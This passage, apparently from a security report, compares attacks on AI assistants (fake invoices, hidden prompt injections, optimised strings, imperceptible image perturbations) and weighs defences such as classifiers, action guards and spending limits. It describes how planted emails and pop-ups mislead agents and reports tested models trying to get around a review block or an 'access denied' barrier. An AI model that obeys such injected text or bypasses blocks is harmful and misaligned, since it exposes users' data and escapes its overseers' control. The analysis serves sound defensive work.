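Criminals also still send plausible lies with nothing hidden in them. In *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, Smalley (2026) reports a campaign of more than a million emails in August 2026. The senders posed as chief executives and asked accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000, with a forwarded thread and invoices that seemed to come from the software company ServiceNow. They wrote the emails for people, but could use the same emails unchanged to attack an AI assistant that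 processes invoices.

Computed perturbations do have everyday users, though not criminal ones. Glaze, a free program from researchers at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to digital artworks so that an image generator trained on them learns a distorted version of the artist's style. Because the program does the calculation, using it takes no more skill than applying a photo filter. Someone could package a criminal tool that is just as easy to use.

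### What the incident reports miss

Investigators find the attacks they know how to look for. Microsoft discovered the loan emails because it already had a rule for those characters. Even that rule at first also flagged messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. Text hidden in an email's code is comparatively easy to search for, but a computed change to a photograph leaves no such marker. If a model misreads the photograph, the model's owner will probably assume it was an ordinary mistake.

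Fully plausible attacks on assistants are also hard to count, because nothing in the text shows that the sender hoped an AI would act on it. If someone sent the auditors' letter to a thousand companies, investigators would most likely record it as fraud against employees. Incident reports therefore probably overstate how common hidden instructions are relative to both imperceptible perturbations and plausible requests.

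An attacker's intent can be uncertain even when investigators can read the text. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* quotes a researcher who found text in a phishing email that closely resembled instructions to an AI. The researcher could not rule out that it was random padding or a deliberate false trail.

The companies also define "indirect" prompt injection differently. In Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, it means hidden text that tries to change a security tool's verdict, and an instruction to an email agent counts as "direct". Zscaler calls an injection indirect whenever the instruction arrives in content that an agent retrieves. Adding up the two companies' "indirect" cases would therefore mix attacks on security tools with attacks on agents.

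Zscaler, Barracuda and Sublime sell protection against the attacks they report, so they gain when customers worry. Zscaler writes that its sandbox tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", although it tested only its own agent. Others exaggerated further. SecurityWeek's headline, *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, reads as if real agents had paid. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, which Zscaler had not reported. A count of crimes based on such entries would include laboratory tests.

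Companies with a commercial interest in raising alarm don't always do so. Scholten and Filar wrote in June that real attacks on AI in email were familiar phishing with added hidden text, not the "futuristic situations where agents click links on their own". Four months later, their company reported an email designed to make an agent forward an invoice. This is only one campaign, but it suggests that descriptions of what attackers do can quickly go out of date.

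The older evidence may also be a poor guide because the targets have changed. A spammer who gets past a filter gains one delivered message, and the filter gives her little feedback. A successful attack on an assistant can be worth more, because the assistant may be able to send files or make payments. The attacker can often practise on her own copy of the assistant or its model, which removes some of the obstacles that made gradients unattractive in 2022. So far, though, the criminals in these reports have not needed gradients, since plain sentences cost almost nothing to send and still work on some models.

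## Which defences work against which kind?

Most defences target one feature of an attack. A filter that deletes white text doesn't stop altered pixels, and training a classifier to withstand altered pixels doesn't help it recognise a fake letter from the auditors. The main exception is a limit on what the system can do, such as a ban on sending files outside the company, which applies however the model was misled.

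### Training on altered pictures

Adversarial training is the standard defence against perturbations. While training a model, the developer also attacks it with altered versions of the training pictures and adjusts the parameters until it labels those correctly too. In symbols, the training program looks for the parameters $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

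The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the change within the limit that raises the loss most. The outer part minimises that worst-case loss, averaged over the training pictures.

The defence relies on real attackers making the kind of change used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier against changes of limited $L_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. It was 15% accurate on pictures that an attacker had slightly warped and 60% accurate on recoloured ones. Classifiers trained specifically against warping and recolouring reached 76% and 81% respectively. Training against several attacks at once generally gives weaker protection against each attack than training against that attack alone.

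Laidlaw and colleagues then replaced the limit on pixel changes with a limit on how noticeable they estimated a change would be to people. A single classifier trained this way reached 68% accuracy on the warped pictures and 73% on the recoloured ones, although it was trained on neither attack. This method protects much better against unfamiliar changes, but it still covers only pictures that look nearly the same as an original.

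Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the program has to attack every batch of pictures before learning from it. With a seven-round attack, each training step takes about eight times as much computation. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network for small colour photographs this way, its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Their stronger attack still reduced the network's accuracy to 45.8%.

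### Noise, compression and resampling

A computed perturbation depends on many tiny changes acting together, so a service can try to disrupt them before the input reaches the model. It can add random noise, save a picture as a compressed JPEG or resample a recording. These steps take very little computation and don't require retraining the model.

Defences that process the input, such as resampling or compression, work best against attackers who haven't prepared for them. Resampling audio to telephone quality removed much of WhisperInject's success, for example, while JPEG compression barely affected the image attack that Jia and colleagues had optimised under varied brightness and colour. An attacker who knows which processing the service uses can include it in the optimisation.

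Stronger processing disrupts more attacks but also destroys detail the model needs, such as the small print on a scanned invoice. Readable attacks survive all of this processing, so the model can still read the request for the salary sheet in a compressed scan of the auditors' letter.

### A guarantee within a radius

Randomised smoothing uses noise in a way that allows a mathematical guarantee. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version in 2019. The program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose that label wins on a noisy copy with probability at least $p_A$, and every other label has a probability of at most $p_B$. No change with an $L_2$ distance below

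$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can then alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1,

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 - (-1.28)) \approx 0.64.$$

The proof works because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. A shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise. In the worst case, it lowers the leading label's share of the vote from 90% to 50% and raises its rival's from 10% to 50%. Any smaller shift leaves the original label ahead.

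A radius of 0.64 is small for a photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change a single value by 64% of the scale. But an attacker who changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image equally can change each by only 0.0017, which is less than half a brightness level out of 255. The attacks on commercial models that allowed 16 levels per value could move an image a distance of about 24. A smoothed classifier might withstand some of those changes, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

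Adding more noise widens the radius if the vote stays equally decisive, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier gave a correct answer with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 on 49% of test pictures. They estimated the probabilities by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, a method that would be far too slow for most services.

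The guarantee doesn't protect against a persuasive email. It covers only inputs close to a given starting point, and the auditors' letter isn't a slightly altered copy of a letter that the assistant handles well. It also means only that the answer will stay the same for nearby inputs, whether or not that answer is right. If an assistant would send the salary file in response to the letter and to almost every slightly scrambled copy of it, smoothing would certify "send the file" as a stable answer. Similar guarantees exist for text with a limited number of changed words, and they have the same limitation.

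### Filters for nonsense text

A filter can recognise an optimised string of characters because it is so unlike normal writing. The usual measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right).$$

Perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, and 5,000 if each token's probability is 1/5,000. The filter blocks any input whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

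Averaging perplexity over a long message can hide a short attack. If 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 come before 20 nonsense tokens with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole message scores only about 35. The filter therefore has to score short stretches of text separately, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. Product codes, tables of figures and languages that the scoring model predicts poorly can all have high perplexity too.

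Fluent text passes a perplexity filter because it consists of words to which a language model assigns high probability. A polished fake letter may even have lower perplexity than a clumsy genuine one. An attacker can also make a search program favour low perplexity so that it produces readable text.

Paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites the user's message, has much the same weakness. Bayoumi and colleagues point out that rewriting should break up an optimised string but leaves a request in ordinary language largely intact. In their tests with fixed harmful requests, paraphrasing lowered the success rate from 34.0% to 31.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. It also adds a model call to every message.

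### Showing the model only what a person sees

Hidden instructions depend on a difference between what people see and what the model reads. A service can remove that difference by rendering the page as a browser would and giving the model either the image or text extracted from it by character-recognition software. The model then no longer receives white text on a white page, and it would not receive the sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz either.

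Faint text is harder to remove because the software can still read it. The service would have to discard anything a typical reader might miss, which could include genuine footnotes. Using screenshots also exposes a system to altered pixels, which can't affect one that reads only extracted text.

The visible page may also leave out evidence that a defence needs. In AdaptiveVPI, the pop-up looked routine, and only the button's address revealed the attack. A service that limits the model to visible content should therefore have other software check where links lead. The model also loses useful hidden material, such as image descriptions written for blind visitors.

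It is simpler to delete zero-width and similar invisible characters before the text reaches a filter or model. This would defeat the two codes that Graves tested and the character that spammers put inside "funding". But deleting every such character will damage some genuine messages, including Persian text and certain flag emojis. Look-alike letters require a separate step that converts them to a standard form.

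An attacker can respond to all of these measures by putting the request in plain view and making it sound ordinary.

### Classifiers that read the content

A content classifier inspects incoming material and blocks anything that seems malicious. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 detectors on 991 malicious text passages and 2,022 malicious images from six attacks against web agents, plus harmless material of similar types. Two people checked every malicious passage for explicit instructions.

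The table shows how often at least one detector flagged each type of material. Five detectors read text and five examined images.

| Material | Detectors | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Near-transparent page text with an explicit instruction | Text | 100% |
| Malicious web text from another attack (VPI) | Text | 98% |
| Malicious emails and messages | Text | 71% |
| Malicious forum posts and issue reports | Text | 61% |
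| Captions of altered pictures, with an explicit instruction | Text | 40% |
| Captions of altered pictures, without one | Text | 8% |
| Pop-ups padded with other text | Text | 1% |
| Malicious page text without an explicit instruction | Text | 0% |
| Screenshots with visible malicious additions | Image | 84–100% |
| Product pictures with imperceptible changes | Image | 29% |
| Screenshots with imperceptible changes | Image | 12–13% |
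| Harmless product pictures | Image | 4% |
| Harmless screenshots | Image | 17% |

The detectors read the page's text directly, so hiding an explicit instruction from people did not help it evade them. Leaving out the instruction made the text almost undetectable. The pop-ups contained instructions, but the surrounding text misled the text detectors. Image detectors did much better on the pop-ups, and GPT-4o alone flagged 75% of the screenshots.

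The combined image detectors failed to detect imperceptible changes to screenshots, flagging harmless screenshots more often than altered ones. One of them, JailGuard, uses the processing idea described above. It makes several modified copies of an image, asks a model to describe each one and flags the image if the descriptions differ too much. It caught 5% of the screenshots altered by the WebInject attack and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones.

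Training a classifier on a particular attack helped only with that attack. A text classifier trained on half of the malicious forum posts caught 90% of the other half but nothing from the other attacks. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the posts by hand to remove explicit instructions, the best detector's catch rate fell from 70% to 36%. They don't report whether the rewritten posts still misled an agent.

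These results are only indirect evidence about human-plausible inputs. Nobody rated how ordinary the material looked, and many of the passages without explicit instructions were software-generated captions of altered pictures. The detectors also relied on models from 2025 or earlier. But the routine wording in AdaptiveVPI evaded detectors in much the same way, so the weakness probably applies to the auditors' letter too.

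The combined text detectors wrongly flagged only 2.5% of harmless posts, but false alarms add up because the pages contained 6.7 posts on average. If the errors are independent, 15.5% of harmless pages would trigger an alarm. If one page in a thousand contains a malicious post and the detectors catch 61% of those, only about one alarm in 250 would be real.

Bayoumi and colleagues used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection, but it labelled 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. They then dropped the classifier and protected every request. Their final defence marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and has the model reread its answer in a fresh context, where the attacker's text can't influence it. The rereading provided most of the extra protection.

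The defence also increased refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. An attacker who could retry still often got past it. Rereading is also better suited to stopping jailbreaks than prompt injection, because weapon instructions look harmful on their own, while an email with a salary sheet attached looks like ordinary office work.

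### Safety training and the 2026 system cards

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and ignore instructions from outsiders. In December 2025, OpenAI described a cycle in which its automated attacker finds a new class of attack on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, and the company then trains the agent to resist it. In one example, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the letter. OpenAI expects the cycle to make attacks harder and more expensive, but doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

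System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, now include success rates for such attacks. The table combines results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with results for Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February card.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
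| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan attacks, 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan attacks, 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks, per query | 0.21% |

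Claude's resistance to attack depended heavily on the setting. The same model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but usually failed after enough attempts on a graphical interface. As with repeated jailbreaks, some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, or 200 attempts would almost always have been enough.

GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on OpenAI's own tests fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI trained Astra with its GPT-Red approach and used GPT-Red's automated attacks in the test, so part of the gain may come from Astra's familiarity with this kind of attack. The Gray Swan result is more independent, but its 1,810 attacks came from contests held earlier in 2026, and nobody had written them to beat Astra. An adaptive attacker might do better than the 8.5% in that result.

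Anthropic wrote in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found both of its November models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted what they would refuse.

None of these figures separates plausible attacks from overt ones. The most successful texts in an earlier Gray Swan contest included fake reasoning and imaginary control panels, and a model can learn to resist those without getting better at judging a routine business request. Safety training should work about as well on hidden instructions as on visible ones with the same wording, because the model receives both as text.

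Layers of defence can make up for one another's failures. OpenAI combines trained refusals with separate classifiers and later investigation of suspicious activity. SecureBio (2026) found in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that an early version of the model with its classifiers switched off rarely refused requests on a biology benchmark about evading screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied a version that also refused them without the classifiers.

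### Checking what the agent is about to do

A guard can check an agent's next action instead of the input that prompted it. This helps against machine-only inputs, because a command to delete a folder looks suspicious even if the image computed to trigger it looks normal. The guard also doesn't need to know which technique the attacker used.

Zhang and colleagues included such a guard, DeAction, in the AdaptiveVPI tests, where refined pop-ups got past the defences about 92% of the time on average. DeAction uses the current screenshot, the user's task, a summary of earlier steps and the proposed action to assess whether the action fits the task. But clicking "Continue" fits almost any task, so a guard that can't see where the button leads has little evidence that the click is harmful.

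The agent also has to accept the guard's decision. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model can block commands that would run outside a protected area. In tests that began just after a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block 5% of the time, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in a badly configured review system. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts.

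Guards also slow the work because a second model must check each action it covers, and they can block legitimate steps that look unusual.

### Limiting what a deceived system can do

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that a control in one part of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. For example, a check on the model's inputs won't find false information already stored in the agent's long-term memory. Controls that limit damage are less affected because they don't need to detect the attack.

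In March 2026, OpenAI recommended designing agents on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. It compared an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer's software caps refunds and flags suspected phishing emails.

OpenAI uses source–sink analysis to identify dangerous combinations. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email or a web page. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending data to a third party. In the salary-sheet example, the source is the outsider's email and the sink is the assistant's ability to send her the file. An attacker needs both, so the company could block the attack at either end. It could have strangers' mail read by an assistant without access to the shared drive, or prevent any assistant from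 sending payroll files outside the company.

ChatGPT has a sink control called Safe Url, which tries to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the assistant to find another way to do the task. The same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and page visits in Deep Research.

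This should work against all four kinds of input, if it recognises the information. Whether an altered image or a polite letter persuaded the assistant, the salary data still has to leave through the same channel. But many attacks don't need to send data to an outsider. An altered product picture can make an agent buy the wrong item, and a fake invoice forwarded to a company's own accounts department stays inside the company. Spending limits and separate payment approval suit those cases better.

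A limit is more reliable if ordinary software enforces it than if the model is only told to follow it. In another OpenAI test, models should have stopped when they met a barrier such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. These were mostly low-stakes cases without the usual system-level safeguards, some of which would probably have stopped the model.

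OpenAI also gives its agents a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The system card compares their behaviour with and without the policy on workplace tasks where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions make mistakes easy. With the policy, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% on GPT-6 Astra. Data leaks fell from 14.1% to 8.8% on Sol but hardly changed on Astra, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These rates measure unintended outcomes on difficult tasks, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the policy would work against an attacker.

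Limits make agents less useful, and frequent confirmation requests remove part of the reason for using them. Users can reduce the risk by giving narrow instructions and keeping the agent logged out of accounts the task doesn't require, as OpenAI advises. An agent told to "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" gives an attacker much more opportunity than one told to find a flight confirmation.

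### What human review adds

Human inspection helps only if the reviewer can perceive what is wrong with the input. A reviewer can usually spot an unintelligible input at a glance, although a filter can do it faster. Looking at the input adds almost nothing against an imperceptible perturbation. Dutta and Zhang's participants missed nearly all of the least visible patches, even with the originals to compare. A reviewer would do better to compare the picture with the model's description of it, since a mismatch such as a pizza and a herd of elephants is easy to see.

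For hidden instructions, showing the reviewer the extracted text beside the finished page would add a lot at little cost.

Plausible requests are the hardest case because the reviewer reads the same convincing words as the model. If a letter claims to come from the auditors, rereading it adds little, so the reviewer has to check elsewhere, for example by calling the auditors on a number she already has.

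Reviewing actions works against more kinds of input than reviewing content. A confirmation screen that reads "Send salaries.xlsx to an address outside the company?" gives the user a chance to stop the attack whether it came from altered pixels or a fake letter. The screen has to show the actual file and recipient, taken from the software rather than the agent's summary, which the attacker may have influenced. OpenAI doesn't report how often users correctly reject a transfer on such a screen.

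The reviewer's attention is also limited. At the false-alarm rate estimated from WAInjectBench, an agent that visits 100 harmless pages a day would trigger about 15 alarms, and a user who has dismissed hundreds of them may not examine the next one. Confirmation is more useful if the system reserves it for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as a payment to a new recipient.

The table summarises how each defence performs against the four kinds of input.

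| Defence | Human-plausible | Hidden instruction | Unintelligible | Imperceptible perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on altered pictures or sounds | No effect | No effect | Only if training included similar inputs | Good against the trained type and size |
| Noise, compression, resampling | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Some, for images and sound | Varies; adaptive attackers can prepare |
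| Randomised smoothing | No effect | No effect | Changes usually too large | Guaranteed, but only for very small changes |
| Perplexity filter | No effect | No effect on fluent text | Good until the attacker optimises for fluency | No effect on images or sound |
| Giving the model only visible content | No effect | Good, except for faint text | No effect | No effect; screenshots may add exposure |
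| Removing invisible characters | No effect | Good if the instruction uses them | No effect | Good for such characters in text, none for images or sound |
| Safety training | Partial | Strong in recent models, weaker after many attempts | Partial | Little direct evidence |
| Content classifiers | Weak | Good for explicit instructions | Good if the input stands out | Weak |
| Checks on proposed actions | Weak if the action looks routine | Better if the action doesn't fit the task | Better if the action doesn't fit the task | Better if the action doesn't fit the task |
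| Limits on data, tools and spending | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage |
| Human review | Useful with an independent check | Useful if the reviewer sees the extracted text | Good if anyone looks | Useful only for outputs and actions |

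## How much weight should a threat model give each kind?

A threat model should weight each kind of attack by the loss it is likely to cause in the particular system. For most email assistants, believable messages should get far more weight than altered pixels. Altered pixels may deserve the most weight for an image filter whose parameters anyone can download.

Gilmer and colleagues started much of this debate in 2018, when they criticised their own field for studying attackers who had little in common with real ones.

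### What attackers are free to change

Gilmer and colleagues classify attacks by how freely the attacker can choose the input.

| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A compromising photo of a particular person, altered to get past a filter |
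| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A television advert that triggers a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Human-plausible inputs belong mostly in the non-suspicious row, but a photograph with imperceptible changes can fit there too.

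Well over fifty papers on defences had assumed roughly the same attacker, who receives a random ordinary input and may change it only within a numerical limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original, and found none. They accept that a subtler change can help by giving the attacker deniability or delaying detection. But an attacker who can't make an undetectable change may still succeed with a visible one, or with a different starting picture.

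The usual examples of adversarial attacks also tend to have easier alternatives, such as knocking over a stop sign instead of altering it. A driver could design a licence plate that a traffic camera misreads, but a person may review the photograph, so a spray that makes the plate unreadable to everyone is more useful. A criminal who tricks a bank's software into misreading the amount on a cheque could likewise be caught when a teller looks at the image.

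The simplest alternative to perturbing an input is to try unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences against perturbations make this attack easier because they lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Small visible changes can also cause errors. When the researchers drew a line at a random angle across pictures of handwritten digits, they typically needed only six queries to find an error.

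They advise starting from attacks that people already carry out against a real system, then working out what those attackers can choose and what they know. They praise a spam filter that Sculley and colleagues designed to withstand misspelled words, because spammers were misspelling words at the time. A blog post about their paper, Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), similarly recommends that companies prepare for "an army of internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things" before they prepare for a sophisticated attacker.

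### When a robust model pays for itself

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most applications may not immediately need models trained to resist adversarial attacks. It defines risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and uses this to compare an ordinary model with a robust one.

Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that a company gives up by using the robust model, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. If every error costs the same, the two models are equally good when

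$$z = Ap.$$

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, ignoring the extra cost of training it.

The assumption about the robust model is generous. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially lost 7.9 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and was still only 45.8% accurate under their stronger attack. To use such figures, let $r$ be the robust model's accuracy under attack, and suppose an error caused by an attacker costs $c$ times as much as an ordinary error. The break-even point is then

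$$c\,p\,r = (1 - p)\,z.$$

Using Mądry and colleagues' figures, if all errors are equally harmful, attackers would have to supply about 15% of all inputs before the robust network was the better choice. If errors on attackers' inputs are ten times as harmful as other errors, 1.7% would be enough, and if they are a hundred times as harmful, 0.17%. The harm from an error therefore matters as much as the number of attacks. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a graph that shows a similar result for another defence, which was better than an undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

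Raff and colleagues would usually try other measures first, such as making users register, adding hand-written rules, or retraining a model every few months so that old attacks stop working. In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition, then collected $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office could have registered people in person and given each of them a cryptographic key.

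They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also recommend robust methods when customers can take a product apart. Researchers took apart the antivirus program Cylance and found text that made it accept malicious files. Other companies should still include robustness in their long-term plans, because attacking the model may become the easiest option left once they have fixed the weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

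### Reasons to worry about perturbations anyway

Security engineers often plan for the worst case because a determined attacker will look for whatever they left undefended. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the others about how to judge a model's errors. He thought that, besides how common errors are, it matters whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Computed perturbations tend to cause errors with these three properties in many undefended image classifiers.

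The worst attacker won't stay within a limit on pixel changes. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for handwritten digits by changing only the background of each picture. The digits stayed readable, but the defence failed every time. A company that tests its model only against small perturbations therefore learns the worst case within that limit, which may be much milder than the worst attack on its system.

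Perturbations are also getting easier to compute, and some attacks now take only minutes on a consumer graphics card. Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge of the target. Nie and colleagues' 2026 attack on commercial models succeeded 77% of the time. The two studies measured different things, but the older figure is no longer a safe basis for dismissing these attacks. Language models have also made convincing lies easier to produce, so easier computation alone doesn't mean perturbations will make up a larger share of attacks.

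Raff and colleagues rate white-box attacks on a model's inputs as impractical for the average company, with a probability close to zero, because the attacker would probably need to break in first and could then do damage more easily in other ways. Open models weaken this argument too. If a company uses a published model, an attacker can download it without breaking in, though she still has to find out which model the company uses and whether it has changed the parameters.

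Finally, some attacks depend on unsuspecting people to spread them. An attacker who wants strangers to share a picture can't cover it with a garish pattern or print instructions across it.

### Does the false-alarm attack refute the 2018 claim?

Shi and colleagues designed an attack that makes image filters reject harmless photographs. The attack depends on strangers in this way, so the researchers require the changes to be imperceptible.

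However, those strangers have no original to compare the picture with, and the attacker chooses which photograph to start from. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, she needs a non-suspicious input with harmless content, which is a looser requirement than an indistinguishable perturbation.

An attacker has little to gain from making a more visible change. On one filter and set of photographs, doubling the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the success rate only from 78.4% to 82.8%. An automated estimate of the visible difference rose from 0.21 to 0.31, where 0 means no difference.

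A real counterexample would need someone who has the original and compares the copy with it, as a news agency might do with photographs it keeps on file. But software can compare two files exactly and detect a change of a single brightness level. The copy would have to look identical to the original only if people made the comparison and software couldn't, perhaps because the copy had been printed or compressed again.

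The 2018 claim therefore holds, but small perturbations still matter. The filters rejected almost none of the unaltered photographs, so an attacker who relied on natural mistakes might have to search for a long time to find one. A computed change lets her use almost any attractive picture. The filter's operator has good reason to defend against these changes, even though the attack would still work if a careful comparison could reveal them.

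Carlini, in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, suggests judging an attack by whether it introduces new ideas, targets a real system and assumes a realistic threat model, and names content filtering as a promising area. Shi and colleagues introduce a new idea and assume a fairly realistic attacker. They tested real filters that anyone can download, but used simulated user requests and did not test a running service. Their results show that the attack is possible, but not how often anyone would attempt it.

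### Estimating the yearly loss

A company can compare the kinds of attack by estimating three numbers for each:

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{success rate after defences} \times \text{loss per success}.$$

The first of two invented companies gives its staff an email assistant and expects 1,000 believable malicious messages a year. About 2% get past its defences, and each success costs $500 on average. The company also expects one altered image a year, with a 20% chance of success.

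The other company runs a photo-editing service and screens uploads with a filter whose weights are public. A rival spreads pictures that the filter might wrongly reject, and each blocked request costs the company $20 in customer support and lost business. Some are plausible images, such as unaltered photographs of toy weapons, and others have computed perturbations. An attempt here means one customer uploading such a picture.

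| System | Kind of attack | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Plausible messages | 1,000 | 2% | $500 | $10,000 |
| Email assistant | Perturbations | 1 | 20% | $500 | $100 |
| Image filter with public weights | Plausible images | 5,000 | 2% | $20 | $2,000 |
| Image filter with public weights | Perturbations | 2,000 | 30% | $20 | $12,000 |

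In the email case, an altered image is ten times as likely to succeed as a plausible message, but the company receives a thousand times as many plausible messages. The two would cause equal losses if the company received 100 altered images a year.

The result for the image filter depends on its weights being public. Pictures computed to fool one filter rarely fool another. If the company switched to a private filter and the perturbations' success rate fell to 4%, they would cost the company $1,600 a year, less than the plausible images.

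A real estimate should also have a separate row for hidden instructions. They take attackers about as little effort as plausible messages, but different defences stop them.

The number of attempts is usually the hardest to estimate because incident reports miss many attacks. Raff and colleagues recommend having experts check a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate an upper limit on the share of inputs that are attacks. If the experts check 3,000 inputs and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.1%. A service that handles a million inputs a year could still receive about 1,000 attacks in that time. The estimate also depends on the experts being able to recognise an attack.

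It helps to check whether the ranking would change if an estimate were wrong. If the number of perturbations is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the email company would lose between $10 and $1,000 to them, still well below $10,000. For the image filter, the same error gives a range of $1,200 to $120,000, so the company should collect better data before relying on the ranking.

The formula also assumes that every success causes a new loss. If two attackers steal the same salary file, the second theft may cost the company much less than the first.

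### Paying for the loss a defence removes

A company should compare what a defence costs with the loss it would prevent. The size of a threat isn't enough to decide how much to spend on it, because the available defences may not reduce it much. A perfect defence against perturbations would save the email company only $100 a year, while a confirmation screen that stopped half the attacks of each kind would save it $5,050.

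In Shi and colleagues' tests, smoothing the pictures reduced the attack's success rate by about a fifth. The same reduction would save the photo-editing company about $2,600 a year, at least until the attackers adapted. Switching to the private filter would save $10,400, so it could be the better choice even if it cost several thousand dollars more.

Sometimes a company should spend money on a smaller threat first. Suppose the only new defence against $10,000 of fraud costs $3,000 and prevents $1,000 of the fraud. Buying that defence would lose the company $2,000, while a $50 rule that removes invisible characters and prevents $400 of losses would save it $350.

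The cost of a defence includes the trouble it causes legitimate users. If a stricter email filter delays 200 genuine messages a year and each delay costs $30 on average, that adds $6,000 a year. Attackers may change methods once a defence works, so the company has to update its estimates.

### Losses too large to average

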